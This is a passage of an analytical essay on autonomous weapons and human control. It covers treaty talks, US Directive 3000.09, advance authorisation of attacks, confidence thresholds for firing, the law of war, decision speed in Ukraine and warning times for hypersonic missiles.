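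The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and requires attackers to take precautions, so a machine that can't tell a soldier from a farmer is unlawful in most places where someone might use it. But the law doesn't explicitly say that a person must make the decision, and a government could claim to comply with no person involved. The ICRC thinks existing law doesn't deal adequately with the particular risks of autonomous weapons. It has the stronger argument on the narrow question of who decides, because a requirement for human decision would be a new rule, but that doesn't settle whether states should want the rule.

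Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the week's talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates spent the last night on a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in an advocacy group's newsletter, describes how the drafts changed. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The final version commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

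An expert group will work out the details in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might fall short. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026). The group could still produce a strong text, but any of the 128 states could then refuse to adopt it.

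### If only one side waits

The argument about rivals is also the most serious objection to the humanitarian case. ARI accepts that if only one side waits for a person to decide, the delay gives the other side an advantage.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the disadvantage disappears if both sides accept the same limit. If each side has to wait five seconds, neither gains an advantage, and both lower the risk of a machine's mistake. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric said that clear red lines "will benefit all States".

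The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the same limits don't affect both sides equally. Requiring human approval does more harm to the army with fewer trained operators, which is often that of the smaller country defending itself. Under jamming, a side that can't get approvals through loses the use of its drones, while a side with better jammers or plenty of fibre-optic cable can keep using them. The weaker side's government might therefore reasonably refuse a rule that applies equally to both.

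Mutual limits also require the rival to agree. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and won a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world gave up the weapon. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could lose members for the same reason, and sooner if governments believe that a few seconds can decide a battle.

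If rival countries agreed to require human approval for attacks, each side would have to know that the other was complying. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't. The difference can be a software setting, which a technician could change the day after an inspection.

Inspectors would therefore need evidence about individual attacks. Each control station would have to record what the operator saw, when the machine proposed the target and when the person approved it, in a form the army couldn't alter later. Somebody outside the army would need the right to read those records after a disputed attack, and a way to confirm that the weapon was running the software the inspectors had examined. A five-second minimum would be easy to check in these records because it is a number, while "meaningful human control",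 the phrase the ICRC prefers, would be much more open to dispute.

Few armies would show an enemy those records during a war, because doing so would reveal the range of their sensors and how their operators work. A neutral body could keep the records sealed until the fighting ended. That would help a court, but it would do little for a commander who suspects during the fighting that the other side has stopped waiting for human decisions.

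Examining wreckage is a rougher check. Engineers who recover a crashed drone may be able to tell whether its software could choose a target without a radio link. It would be much harder to show that the drone had done so on a particular day, or that no operator had picked the target before the link failed. Congress could enforce ARI's rule more easily, because it can order the Pentagon to hand over its logs but has no such power over Russia.

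## The case for setting human limits before the fight

Supporters of advance authorisation argue that a person can control a weapon without taking part in the last seconds before it strikes. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an approval, but it can follow limits on target, area and time that were set in advance, and stop under conditions set the same way. The officer may have hours to decide on those limits before a fight in which the weapon has to act within seconds.

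### Deciding at launch

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, explained his version of this view in a 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He began with a radar-homing missile from the 1980s. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead fires the missile. After a certain distance it turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile or can call it back, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Armed forces accept this, Horowitz argues, because the law holds people responsible for using force whether they use a guided missile or a bow and arrow.

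A newer drone might carry software trained to recognise Russian tanks, fly to an area and check images until it finds a tank. In Horowitz's view, a trained person still made the decision by choosing to launch that weapon in that place. The remaining question is whether the drone works at least as well as the weapons it replaces, and he expects armed forces to be strict about that because their own lives depend on it. But they have less incentive to prevent a drone from mistaking tractors for tanks, which mostly kills other people, than from overlooking tanks, which gets its users killed.

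Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, puts more weight on what happens when a weapon fails. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he judged the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before a person regained control. A single homing missile can hit one wrong target, while a battery with dozens of missiles can repeat the same mistake until it runs out or somebody stops it. For Scharre, a cap on the number of shots and a person able to step in can each matter as much as a list of permitted targets.

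Like Bode and Watts, Lauren Kahn argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that a person's mere presence offers little protection. In her best example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer does better without them. The pilot remains responsible but has no direct control. Unlike combat, though, a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and no enemy is trying to fool the computer.

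Schneider asked Horowitz what use the legal duties are if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replied that this worry would count against working with the Pentagon on anything, and isn't specific to autonomous weapons. But autonomous weapons do raise a particular problem. With advance authorisation, one officer can loosen the limits on a thousand drones, whereas an unlawful order to a thousand drone operators needs all of them to obey it, and some may refuse.

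### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out the US rules on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so the directive includes its own. As is usual, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input. That definition has barely changed since the Federation of American Scientists quoted it in 2012.

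A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These include missiles that nobody can steer after launch, if the crew use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the chosen target. The classification therefore depends partly on what the pilot knew. A missile fired at a particular radar is semi-autonomous, but the same missile sent to look for any radar in a valley would be selecting its own target.

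The directive doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it calls for, so the level can differ between a ship's gun and a hunting drone. It is more specific about limits, which make advance authorisation a design rule. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator before continuing. A jammed drone can't contact the operator, so it has to break off.

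People who authorise or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz says these duties, rather than the directive, keep people involved in decisions about force. The directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons.

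Before development begins, the three senior reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael, who wants wider freedom to use AI, holds the research and engineering post. The under secretary for acquisition takes his place for the review before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in an emergency, but not the legal review. Scharre told Breaking Defense that developers hadn't known whom to approach under the old version, and that the 2023 text set up a working process. Horowitz described the changes at the time as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

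Besides weapons for supervised local defence, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, as well as autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment. The rules on human judgment still apply to exempt weapons.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive in 2026. The last confirmed version dates from January 2023. In June, a White House order called for an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed on 3 September.

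Any new text will have to address software that chooses targets before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software, from the sensor feeds to the choice of what to strike and when, should count as a weapon system. Just Security would instead tighten the existing definitions. CSIS has the better case, because advance authorisation means little if a program proposes the target list, the area and the timing and a busy officer accepts all three.

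### A ship in a strait

Suppose a warship is about to pass through a strait where it may come under missile attack. Its radar detects low-flying objects 20 kilometres away. Confirming a track, passing the order and getting an interceptor to the target take 10 seconds, and the captain thinks an officer needs at least 15 more to judge what the object is. (All the numbers are invented.) An object flying faster than 800 metres a second covers the 20 kilometres in less than 25 seconds, which is too fast for a person to judge it. The captain therefore lets the machine fire at anything faster than that and leaves the decision on anything slower to the officer.

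During the passage, a missile approaches the ship at 1,600 metres a second. An airliner that has just taken off from a coastal airport also flies towards the ship, at 220 metres a second.

| Limit set beforehand | Missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Target: in the air and approaching at over 800 metres a second | Meets it | Too slow |
| Area: within 20 kilometres of the ship | Meets it | Meets it |
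| Duration: the four hours of the passage | Meets it | Meets it |
| Stop if an officer switches the system off, if the radar fails its self-test, or after ten shots | No reason to stop | No reason to stop |

The missile would arrive in 12.5 seconds. After the 10 seconds of deductions, the decision window is 2.5 seconds, which is long enough for a computer but far too short for the officer. The system fires at the missile but not at the airliner, which the officer has about 80 seconds to identify.

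The speed limit protects against several human errors. A frightened crew may mistake the airliner for an attacker, as the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes did in 1988, but the machine won't fire at it on its own, even if the airliner's pilot has forgotten to switch on the transponder that identifies the aircraft. The time limit protects against a crew forgetting to turn the system off after the strait, and the cap of ten shots stops the system from emptying its magazine at false echoes.

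But only one of the four limits, the minimum speed, protects the airliner. If the radar confuses the two tracks and gives the airliner the missile's speed, the airliner meets every condition. The same happens if someone enters the minimum speed as 80 instead of 800. An interceptor might also miss the missile and home in on the airliner behind it, which no limit on when to fire would prevent.

The captain's choice also has a drawback. Many anti-ship missiles fly at about 250 metres a second, hardly faster than the airliner. The system doesn't engage them, so the officer has to, with 70 seconds to deal with one. If twenty come at once, that leaves three and a half seconds each. The captain could lower the minimum speed to 200 metres a second so that the system engages them all, but the airliner would then be fast enough to count as a target too. Another limit, perhaps on height, would have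 to protect the airliner, and it would also protect a missile diving from above. The main advantage of advance authorisation is that the captain can settle all this calmly the day before, though that still means choosing which mistakes to risk.

### The Swedish drone

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, found several objects and rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable. It flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but didn't intervene. The limits included an area that a person had drawn on a map (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026).

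Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more detail on how targets are chosen. The user sets the criteria for a mission, and the software scores every object it detects, pursues the one with the highest score, and can switch if a more valuable one appears. The software could recognize three kinds of vehicle, which carried missile launchers, radars or command posts. Scaleout names a different drone from the one in the press reports, so it may be describing another flight at the same demonstration.

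Nobody had selected the engineering vehicle before the drone took off. A person chose the kind of target and the drone chose the individual one, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definitions. It was also a supervised one, because the pilot could have stopped it. The test shows that a small drone can follow a target ranking within a boundary, both set by people. It provides little evidence of how well the boundary would protect anyone if the link failed, and there were presumably no civilian vehicles, such as school buses, on the range.

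Other Nordic systems require a human decision at a different point. A Norwegian swarm can search a set area for enemy targets, but the operator then decides what to do about them, a researcher explains in *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute, FFI. Drones that the Danish company Nordic Wing has sold to Sweden need a person to confirm the target. They also have good stopping conditions, since a drone destroys itself in the air if it can't find its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical fault or loses its radio link for a long time, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*.

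A less careful user can set much looser limits. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe Russia let AI choose the final target. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), the drone's object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, which makes it useful evidence of what someone told the drone to look for. A more careful list of targets wouldn't have saved these three people, because they died when the drone missed, but keeping it away from streets with people in them might have.

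### Choosing the confidence level

Limits on target type, area and time are fairly easy to state. Recognition software requires a less obvious limit. It gives only a score for how likely an object is to be a tank, so someone has to decide how high the score must be before the weapon fires.

White (2026), a deputy director at the US Army War College, thinks command is heading this way. He describes systems that predict what is about to happen and act as soon as the prediction passes a preset confidence level. Observing, orienting and deciding become a single step, and the commander sets the conditions beforehand. White calls this placing "humans-before the-loop".

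The choice of level is a choice between two errors. The weapon may fire at something harmless, or it may hold fire and let a real threat through. If a commander can put even rough weights on the harm from each, the level follows:

lowest score for firing = harm of a wrongful shot ÷ (harm of a wrongful shot + harm of a missed threat)

The threshold for firing should be the probability at which the expected harm from firing equals the expected harm from holding fire. Suppose a missile hitting the ship is 99 times as bad as wasting an interceptor. The ship should then fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile, as long as it has interceptors to spare and nothing else is in the sky. For a lorry beside a farmhouse, a commander might consider killing a family 19 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. The lorry would then have to be more than 95% likely to be a launcher to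 justify firing. White recommends a similar pattern, with near-certainty required in a tense stand-off and a lower threshold for defence when survival depends on speed.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed an 89% probability for a military vehicle and the drone then struck automatically. If 89% were the minimum score for a strike, whoever set it would be treating a wrongful strike as about eight times as bad as a missed target. That ratio might be reasonable on a battlefield with no civilians, but few people would accept it in a town. An engineer who picks 89% because the software performed well in trials makes the same moral choice without noticing.

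The score can also be wrong. Suppose the software flags nine in ten tanks as tanks, but also one in ten tractors. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 90% of the flagged vehicles are tanks. In farmland with nine tractors for every tank, only half of the vehicles flagged by the same software are tanks. A commander who trusts the 90% figure there will destroy about as many tractors as tanks.

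White adds that an enemy can feed false signals into the sensors, and that software trained on past data can't predict something new. He wants teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and alarms that warn commanders of deception. A machine should default to restraint when its assessment is uncertain. He would also make staff reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand at random intervals, so that they don't lose the skill. These precautions are sensible, but nearly all the work has to be done before a weapon is fired.

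White doesn't distinguish clearly enough between two kinds of prediction in his examples. Aegis, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome predict where a missile will be in a few seconds, which is mostly physics. He also discusses systems that forecast what an enemy intends to do and act before the enemy does. Because an enemy general can change his mind, a confidence level that works well for a missile's path is a poor guide to how far a commander can trust a forecast of an attack that nobody has launched yet.

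### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war is the hardest test for advance authorisation. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they must not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Sweden is a party to the protocol. The United States never ratified it but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

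A planner can do much of this before launch, sometimes better than an operator who has five seconds to decide. The planner can study a week of traffic on a road, exclude the streets around a hospital and choose an hour when the market is closed.

But Article 57 also requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. This rule doesn't specify to whom the problem must become apparent or, unlike the planning duties, who must act.

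On the permissive reading, the duty applies only when someone learns of the problem and can still act on it. No one can recall an artillery shell or Horowitz's radar-homing missile, and nobody thinks that makes either weapon unlawful. On this reading, a machine that no one can recall is also lawful if the planner took proper care, and the commander is responsible for the choice to launch it.

Under the strict reading, the duty to stop an attack that becomes unlawful lasts until the weapon strikes. A commander who deliberately chooses a weapon that can't be stopped, when a stoppable one would do, has given up the means of obeying the law. Either a person must be able to watch the attack and intervene, or the weapon must be able to detect that the attack has become unlawful and break it off.

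Software could manage part of that, for example by aborting a drone's attack if its sensors detect a bus near the target or a red cross on the roof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes tying every AI system, including autonomous weapons, to a legally responsible person and having software check each act against the applicable law as it happens. The paper lists practical testing among the open questions. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage would be especially hard to automate, since the advantage may depend on a battle 50 kilometres away that the drone has no data on.

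Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If a drone's whole two-hour search is a single attack, the commander decided on it and took precautions at launch. If every strike is a separate attack, someone ought to decide on each one, which nobody can do without a radio link.

The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks because a shell lands within a minute or two, usually on a place somebody has chosen for a reason, and little changes in that time. In two hours, a unit can surrender or a column of refugees can reach the road. The strict reading, taken literally, would ban the shell, while the permissive one would let a drone search for targets for a week using information that was reliable only for an afternoon. It makes more sense to let an unrecallable weapon operate only for as long as the planner's information is likely to stay true. That might be four hours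 for fast objects approaching a ship at sea, and a few minutes for lorries on a busy road.

Even a short time limit can't allow for news that arrives after launch. If a drone takes off at 11:30 with an hour to search and no radio link, and the two sides agree at 11:50 to a ceasefire from noon, the drone will keep looking for targets until 12:30.

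## The case that the shortage of time is exaggerated

Sceptics think most of the important decisions in war allow much more time than a shot at an incoming missile. A government deciding whether to fight, or a general deciding where to attack, normally has days or months, and diplomats usually need weeks to arrange a ceasefire. How long a war lasts depends on supplies, politics, the weather and the enemy at least as much as on reaction time.

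Most sceptics accept that a crew under missile attack has only seconds, but they object to treating that crew's situation as typical. Some also doubt that hypersonic missiles cut warning times as much as people assume, citing calculations by the physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright.

### How much time a faster decision saves

The benefit of deciding faster depends on how much of the total time the decision takes. On the ship in the strait, the officer's judgment took 15 of the 25 seconds, so a computer that judges almost instantly saves 60% of the time. But if a brigade needs six hours to plan an attack and 42 hours to move its troops, fuel and ammunition into place, software that cuts the planning to six minutes saves only 12%, because the move still takes 42 hours.

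An article in *Small Wars Journal* makes the same point, arguing that distance and the space aboard ships and aircraft will always limit what it calls operational speed. Even cyberattacks, which have no distance to cover, can take a long time to organise. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) attributes this to the people and bureaucracies that have to agree on an attack's purpose. Handing the decision to a superhuman machine might not remove the delay, since somebody would still have to find out what those people wanted.

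A 12% saving in time can still matter if the enemy leaves a road unguarded for only as long as the time saved. A staff that plans in minutes can also throw away a bad plan and start again. But neither advantage requires the machine to approve its own plan. A general who spends half an hour reading the plan uses about 1% of the 48 hours.

### Johnson's criticism of the decision cycle

James Johnson, a specialist in strategic studies, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that armed forces pursuing speed have adopted too little of Boyd's thinking. He contrasts the simple four-step loop with the fuller version that Boyd presented in 1995, in which orientation matters most. Commanders make sense of new information through their experience and culture, which affects both what they decide and what they look for next. A column of lorries heading for a border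 may look like an invasion to one officer and like an exercise to another who has seen it every spring. A faster satellite feed shows both officers the column sooner, but doesn't settle which of them is right.

Boyd also expected the cycle to run more slowly at higher levels, where commanders have more to control. Johnson quotes Boyd's warning that the faster rhythm lower down "must work within the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels". If a battalion's software finds and strikes targets faster than its division can plan, the battalion may destroy a bridge that the division meant to cross the next morning.

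Johnson separates prediction from judgment. Software may predict where a lorry will be in ten minutes, but somebody has to judge whether destroying it is worth the danger to people nearby. His own examples are larger questions that nobody answers better by deciding in a second, such as which national interests justify losing soldiers' lives and when a state should seek peace instead of escalating.

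He also points out that armies can save time by delegating to people. Under "mission command", a senior commander sets the aim and lets junior officers choose how to achieve it, so they don't have to keep asking for permission. Better data can undo this, because a general who can watch a platoon on live video may be tempted to direct it from hundreds of kilometres away, which slows the platoon and gives its lieutenant less practice at deciding.

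Parts of the article are out of date. Johnson was writing in 2022 about software built for single tasks, and he thought machines could not reason through unfamiliar situations as people do, but AI models have since become much better at this. His point about aims has held up better because it concerns who should choose them, and being more capable doesn't give a machine that authority. Johnson also accepts that Boyd's loop is an analogy, not a tested theory, so it can't show whether the faster side wins.

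History is a better guide, but its evidence is mixed. The military writer William Lind, in a comment on the website Slightly East of New, wonders whether a decision loop so slow it is barely perceptible can beat a fast one, and offers Afghanistan as an example. The Taliban outlasted much faster American forces and took Kabul after twenty years. Roberts, in *Speed, acceleration, or patience*, thinks the record of military campaigns generally favours patience. But the Taliban could wait because the Americans could go home. Saddam Hussein's army could not wait out the 2003 invasion and collapsed within weeks.

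### Urgency as a choice

Sceptics also accuse armed forces of creating much of the urgency themselves. In their account, militaries buy systems that speed up operations, find that their staff can't keep up, and then give that as the reason to automate the next step.

Suppose an army's analysts find 20 targets a day and two officers check them. The army then buys software that finds 400 a day. The officers now have a twentieth as long to check each target, although the enemy is moving no faster. The army could train another 38 officers or strike fewer targets. But letting software do the checking is cheaper than training officers, and more tempting than striking fewer targets.

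*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the same circle on a larger scale: AI speeds up war, and faster war makes AI more necessary. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) adds that when software presents its options as urgent, officers and politicians gradually change their minds about how much delay is reasonable. A leader may then feel rushed even if waiting a day would do no harm.

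Buyers and sellers of military software both advertise speed. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defense secretary, said AI could "help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and improve their quality, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports that the US Army awarded the software company Salesforce a ten-year contract worth $5.6 billion. Salesforce promises "quicker, more effective decisions" from putting scattered data on one platform. This is useful, but it has little to do with incoming missiles.

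The wish for speed is also much older than the threats that now justify it. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes a 1969 speech in which General William Westmoreland, then head of the US Army, predicted an automated battlefield that would help commanders make "sound and timely decisions". In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about a decade and a billion dollars on a programme that included software to help naval commanders plan quickly, with mixed results. The Army later promised that its Future Combat System would let soldiers "see first, understand first, act first". A 2012 RAND assessment largely judged it a failure, partly because its timetable was too aggressive.

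By 2022 the Pentagon was again trying to link sensors and commanders across all its services. Members of the team behind the effort argued that decision timelines would shrink to "milliseconds". That is believable for a jammer or an automatic gun, but hardly any of a general's orders take effect that quickly. Officials also often used the phrase "speed of relevance". The Strategy Bridge's *How Relevant Is the Speed of Relevance* pointed out that the services did not all interpret it the same way.

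Reynolds, who wrote *Speed and war in US military thought* (*Millennium*, 2025), has studied why officers raised to admire bold, intuitive commanders came to accept machines in that role. *From Heroes to Machines* (CISAC, 2023), a Stanford talk announcement that summarises his research, attributes the change to beliefs about speed and knowledge that took hold after the Second World War. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) similarly finds that American and Western thinking has favoured tempo and initiative over mass and attrition since about the end of the Vietnam War. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* (Dakota Digital Academy) calls the resulting dependence on automation "not fated but a choice".

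This history is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fast command systems regardless of the threat at the time, but weaker evidence that the threat is exaggerated now. SAGE, the air defence network of the 1950s, also suited a military that liked computers, but the Soviet bombers it was meant to track were real.

### The opponent's pace

Armed forces reply that they can't choose how fast their opponent fights. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) argues that machines' quicker reactions would give them an edge in decision-making, and that the combined effect could be a faster campaign. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to "prove to be decisive". A passage in *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) says that other armed forces might have to copy AI-driven swarms to survive, if the swarms worked.

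The reply is a good argument against the idea that a single country can opt out. Armies can choose together how fast to fight, even if each has little choice on its own.

Still, an opponent's faster decisions force the defender to decide faster only where they lead to faster action. If an enemy staff plans a landing in an hour instead of a week, its ships still take just as long to load and cross the sea. The defender loses some of the warning that a week of planning might have given, but keeps the warning from the loading and the crossing. *The Singularity Warfare* also cites Vladimir Putin's remark that an army which falls behind for a few weeks suffers higher losses, but a lag of weeks puts pressure on engineers and factories rather than on missile crews.

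Armies also have to guess how far an opponent has automated. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that fear of an adversary's AI may speed up the delegation of higher-level decisions more than real advances in capability do. If an army automates because it wrongly thinks its rival already has, it gives the rival a real reason to do the same.

### Seconds and months in Ukraine

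Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that commanders who once had time to think will have to decide in seconds, and that wars that might have lasted years may end in months or even weeks. The war in Ukraine, now in its fifth year, is a partial test of these predictions.

A small attack drone flies at roughly 100 kilometres an hour, so soldiers who notice one 500 metres away have only about 18 seconds to shoot at it or take cover. But a pilot who launched it from ten kilometres away has already had nearly six minutes to look for a target.

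The front moves far more slowly than the drone. Figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research institute that maps the fighting every day, appear in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). They show Russian forces seizing or consolidating 139.85 square kilometres in October 2026 and losing 167.14, a net loss of 27.29. Along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, that is an average shift of 27 metres in a month, which the drone covers in about one second. Adding the gains and losses instead of subtracting them gives about 300 metres, or 11 seconds of flight.

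November was similar. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an ISW estimate that Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, but *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Kostenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres and Russia lost ground overall. The changes are so small that observers disagree about which side advanced.

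Fast attacks may even help keep the front slow. Drones can spot troops gathering for an assault and hit them within minutes, so both armies spread their soldiers out, and a few scattered soldiers can rarely take much ground. Minefields and shortages of infantry slow advances further.

The brief attacks also add up. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an obvious interest in a high figure, counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October, more than one a minute. ISW says that Russia is recruiting too few soldiers to replace its losses. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, finds that between January 2025 and November 2026, Russia tended to gain less ground in the months when it lost more men. Quick attacks could therefore still decide the war, but over months or years, by killing and seriously wounding soldiers faster than Russia can recruit them.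 A paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies about warfare built around faster decisions accepts that in a war of attrition, the lethality and survivability of individual units could matter just as much as decision speed.

The war in Ukraine has supported the prediction of rushed engagements but not the prediction of short wars. People still fly most of the drones there, so the war doesn't show what would happen if one side let its machines attack without waiting for people. A war fought mainly with ships and aircraft might move much faster, since neither side could dig in.

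A slow front also does not give people under attack more time to respond. The front line in Donetsk has barely moved, but the crews defending Kyiv have no more time to stop a missile as a result. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) describes Russia stepping up its strikes on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime strikes in a row.

### Which decisions the argument covers

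The sceptics have a strong case when the decision is whether to start a war, how to plan a campaign or which targets to put on a list. Their argument also applies to most attacks on buildings, bridges and parked vehicles, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. It applies less well to mobile launchers, which may fire and drive away before anyone has finished checking them.

The argument that the shortage of time is exaggerated is weakest for last-second missile defence. Johnson himself writes that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgments are precise and fairly predictable. Missile defence comes close to meeting both conditions, despite the Patriot accidents. Dakota Digital Academy's article, which mostly argues for keeping more people in the loop, also accepts that armed forces must risk using highly automated systems where speed is critical.

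A sceptic could fairly say that the navy chose to send its ship through a narrow strait, and that a different route or an aircraft watching from above would have given the captain more warning. The navy can make either change before the next passage, but the officer already in the strait still has two and a half seconds.

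## How much warning hypersonic weapons leave

The officer in the strait had two and a half seconds partly because the missile was fast and partly because the ship's radar didn't detect it until it was 20 kilometres away. If the radar had detected the same missile at 200 kilometres, the officer would have had nearly two minutes. Detection distance depends on the weapon's altitude and the defender's sensors, so two missiles of the same speed can leave very different amounts of time.

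### Why gliders slow down

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) tests a claim that supporters often make, that hypersonic weapons reach distant targets in a fraction of the time a ballistic missile needs. The paper uses a computer model to compare a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011, with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket.

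In the model, the rocket throws the glider above the atmosphere. The glider falls back in, pulls up and begins to glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from where it started. By then it is 49 kilometres up and travelling at 6.1 kilometres a second. It has no engine, and the air that holds it up also slows it down. The HTV-2 got about 2.6 units of lift for each unit of drag, according to James Acton's analysis in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015). For level flight, that ratio gives a simple estimate of the braking:

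speed lost each second = (9.8 ÷ 2.6) × (1 − v² ÷ 7.9²)

The loss is in metres a second and the speed, v, in kilometres a second. An object moving at 7.9 kilometres a second is in orbit and needs no lift. As a glider slows below that speed, lift has to carry more of its weight, and it loses speed faster. At 6 kilometres a second, lift carries less than half of the weight, and the glider loses about 1.6 metres a second every second. At 3 kilometres a second, lift carries most of the weight, and the loss doubles to 3.2. In Tracy and Wright's full model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres.

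A ballistic warhead avoids most of this drag because it spends most of its flight in space. But its usual path is longer because it climbs more than 1,000 kilometres. For a flight from Russia to the United States, the model gives about 30 minutes for the warhead and 25 for the glider. A ballistic missile can also take a lower path, known as a depressed trajectory, by turning towards its target soon after launch. It then arrives before the glider, but with less range or payload.

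Tracy and Wright conclude that hypersonic weapons will not cut delivery times between the United States, Russia and China. That is true if they are compared with a ballistic missile on the fastest path it could take. But a hypersonic weapon leaves the defender about five minutes less, out of 30, than a ballistic missile on its usual path.

### What satellites and radars can see

Since the 1970s, the United States and Russia have had satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. According to Aerospace America, the American satellites were mainly meant to ensure retaliation for a Soviet attack, so tracking each missile to its target mattered less. These satellites will detect the launch of a hypersonic glider because its rocket is as bright as any other long-range missile's.

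Satellites can also see much of the glide. Friction with the air heats the glider's skin to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius, while a ballistic warhead coasting through space stays near or below room temperature. Tracy and Wright compared the glider's infrared glow with the sensitivity of American satellites. They found that the older type could see a glider that started at 6 kilometres a second for the first 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three-quarters of its maximum glide range. A newer type could see it for practically the whole glide. Little is public about the newer satellites, so that result relies on a 2004 study of a similar hypothetical system.

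Even the newer type would lose track of the glider once it slowed to about 1.6 kilometres a second. From there the glider could still fly 400 kilometres forward or turn up to 200 kilometres to the side, which puts an area the size of Pennsylvania at risk. Ground radar should be able to detect it by then.

A glider has its greatest advantage over a ballistic missile against ground radar. Carnegie (2013), a research institute, summarises Acton's point that a glider at 30 to 40 kilometres is essentially invisible to early-warning radars. The curve of the Earth hides it for most of its flight, while radar can see a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from more than 3,000 kilometres away. Kaushal (2025), in *The Operational and Strategic Ramifications of Hypersonic Weapons*, agrees that radar detects a glider far later, but notes that a ballistic missile on a low path also shortens the warning.

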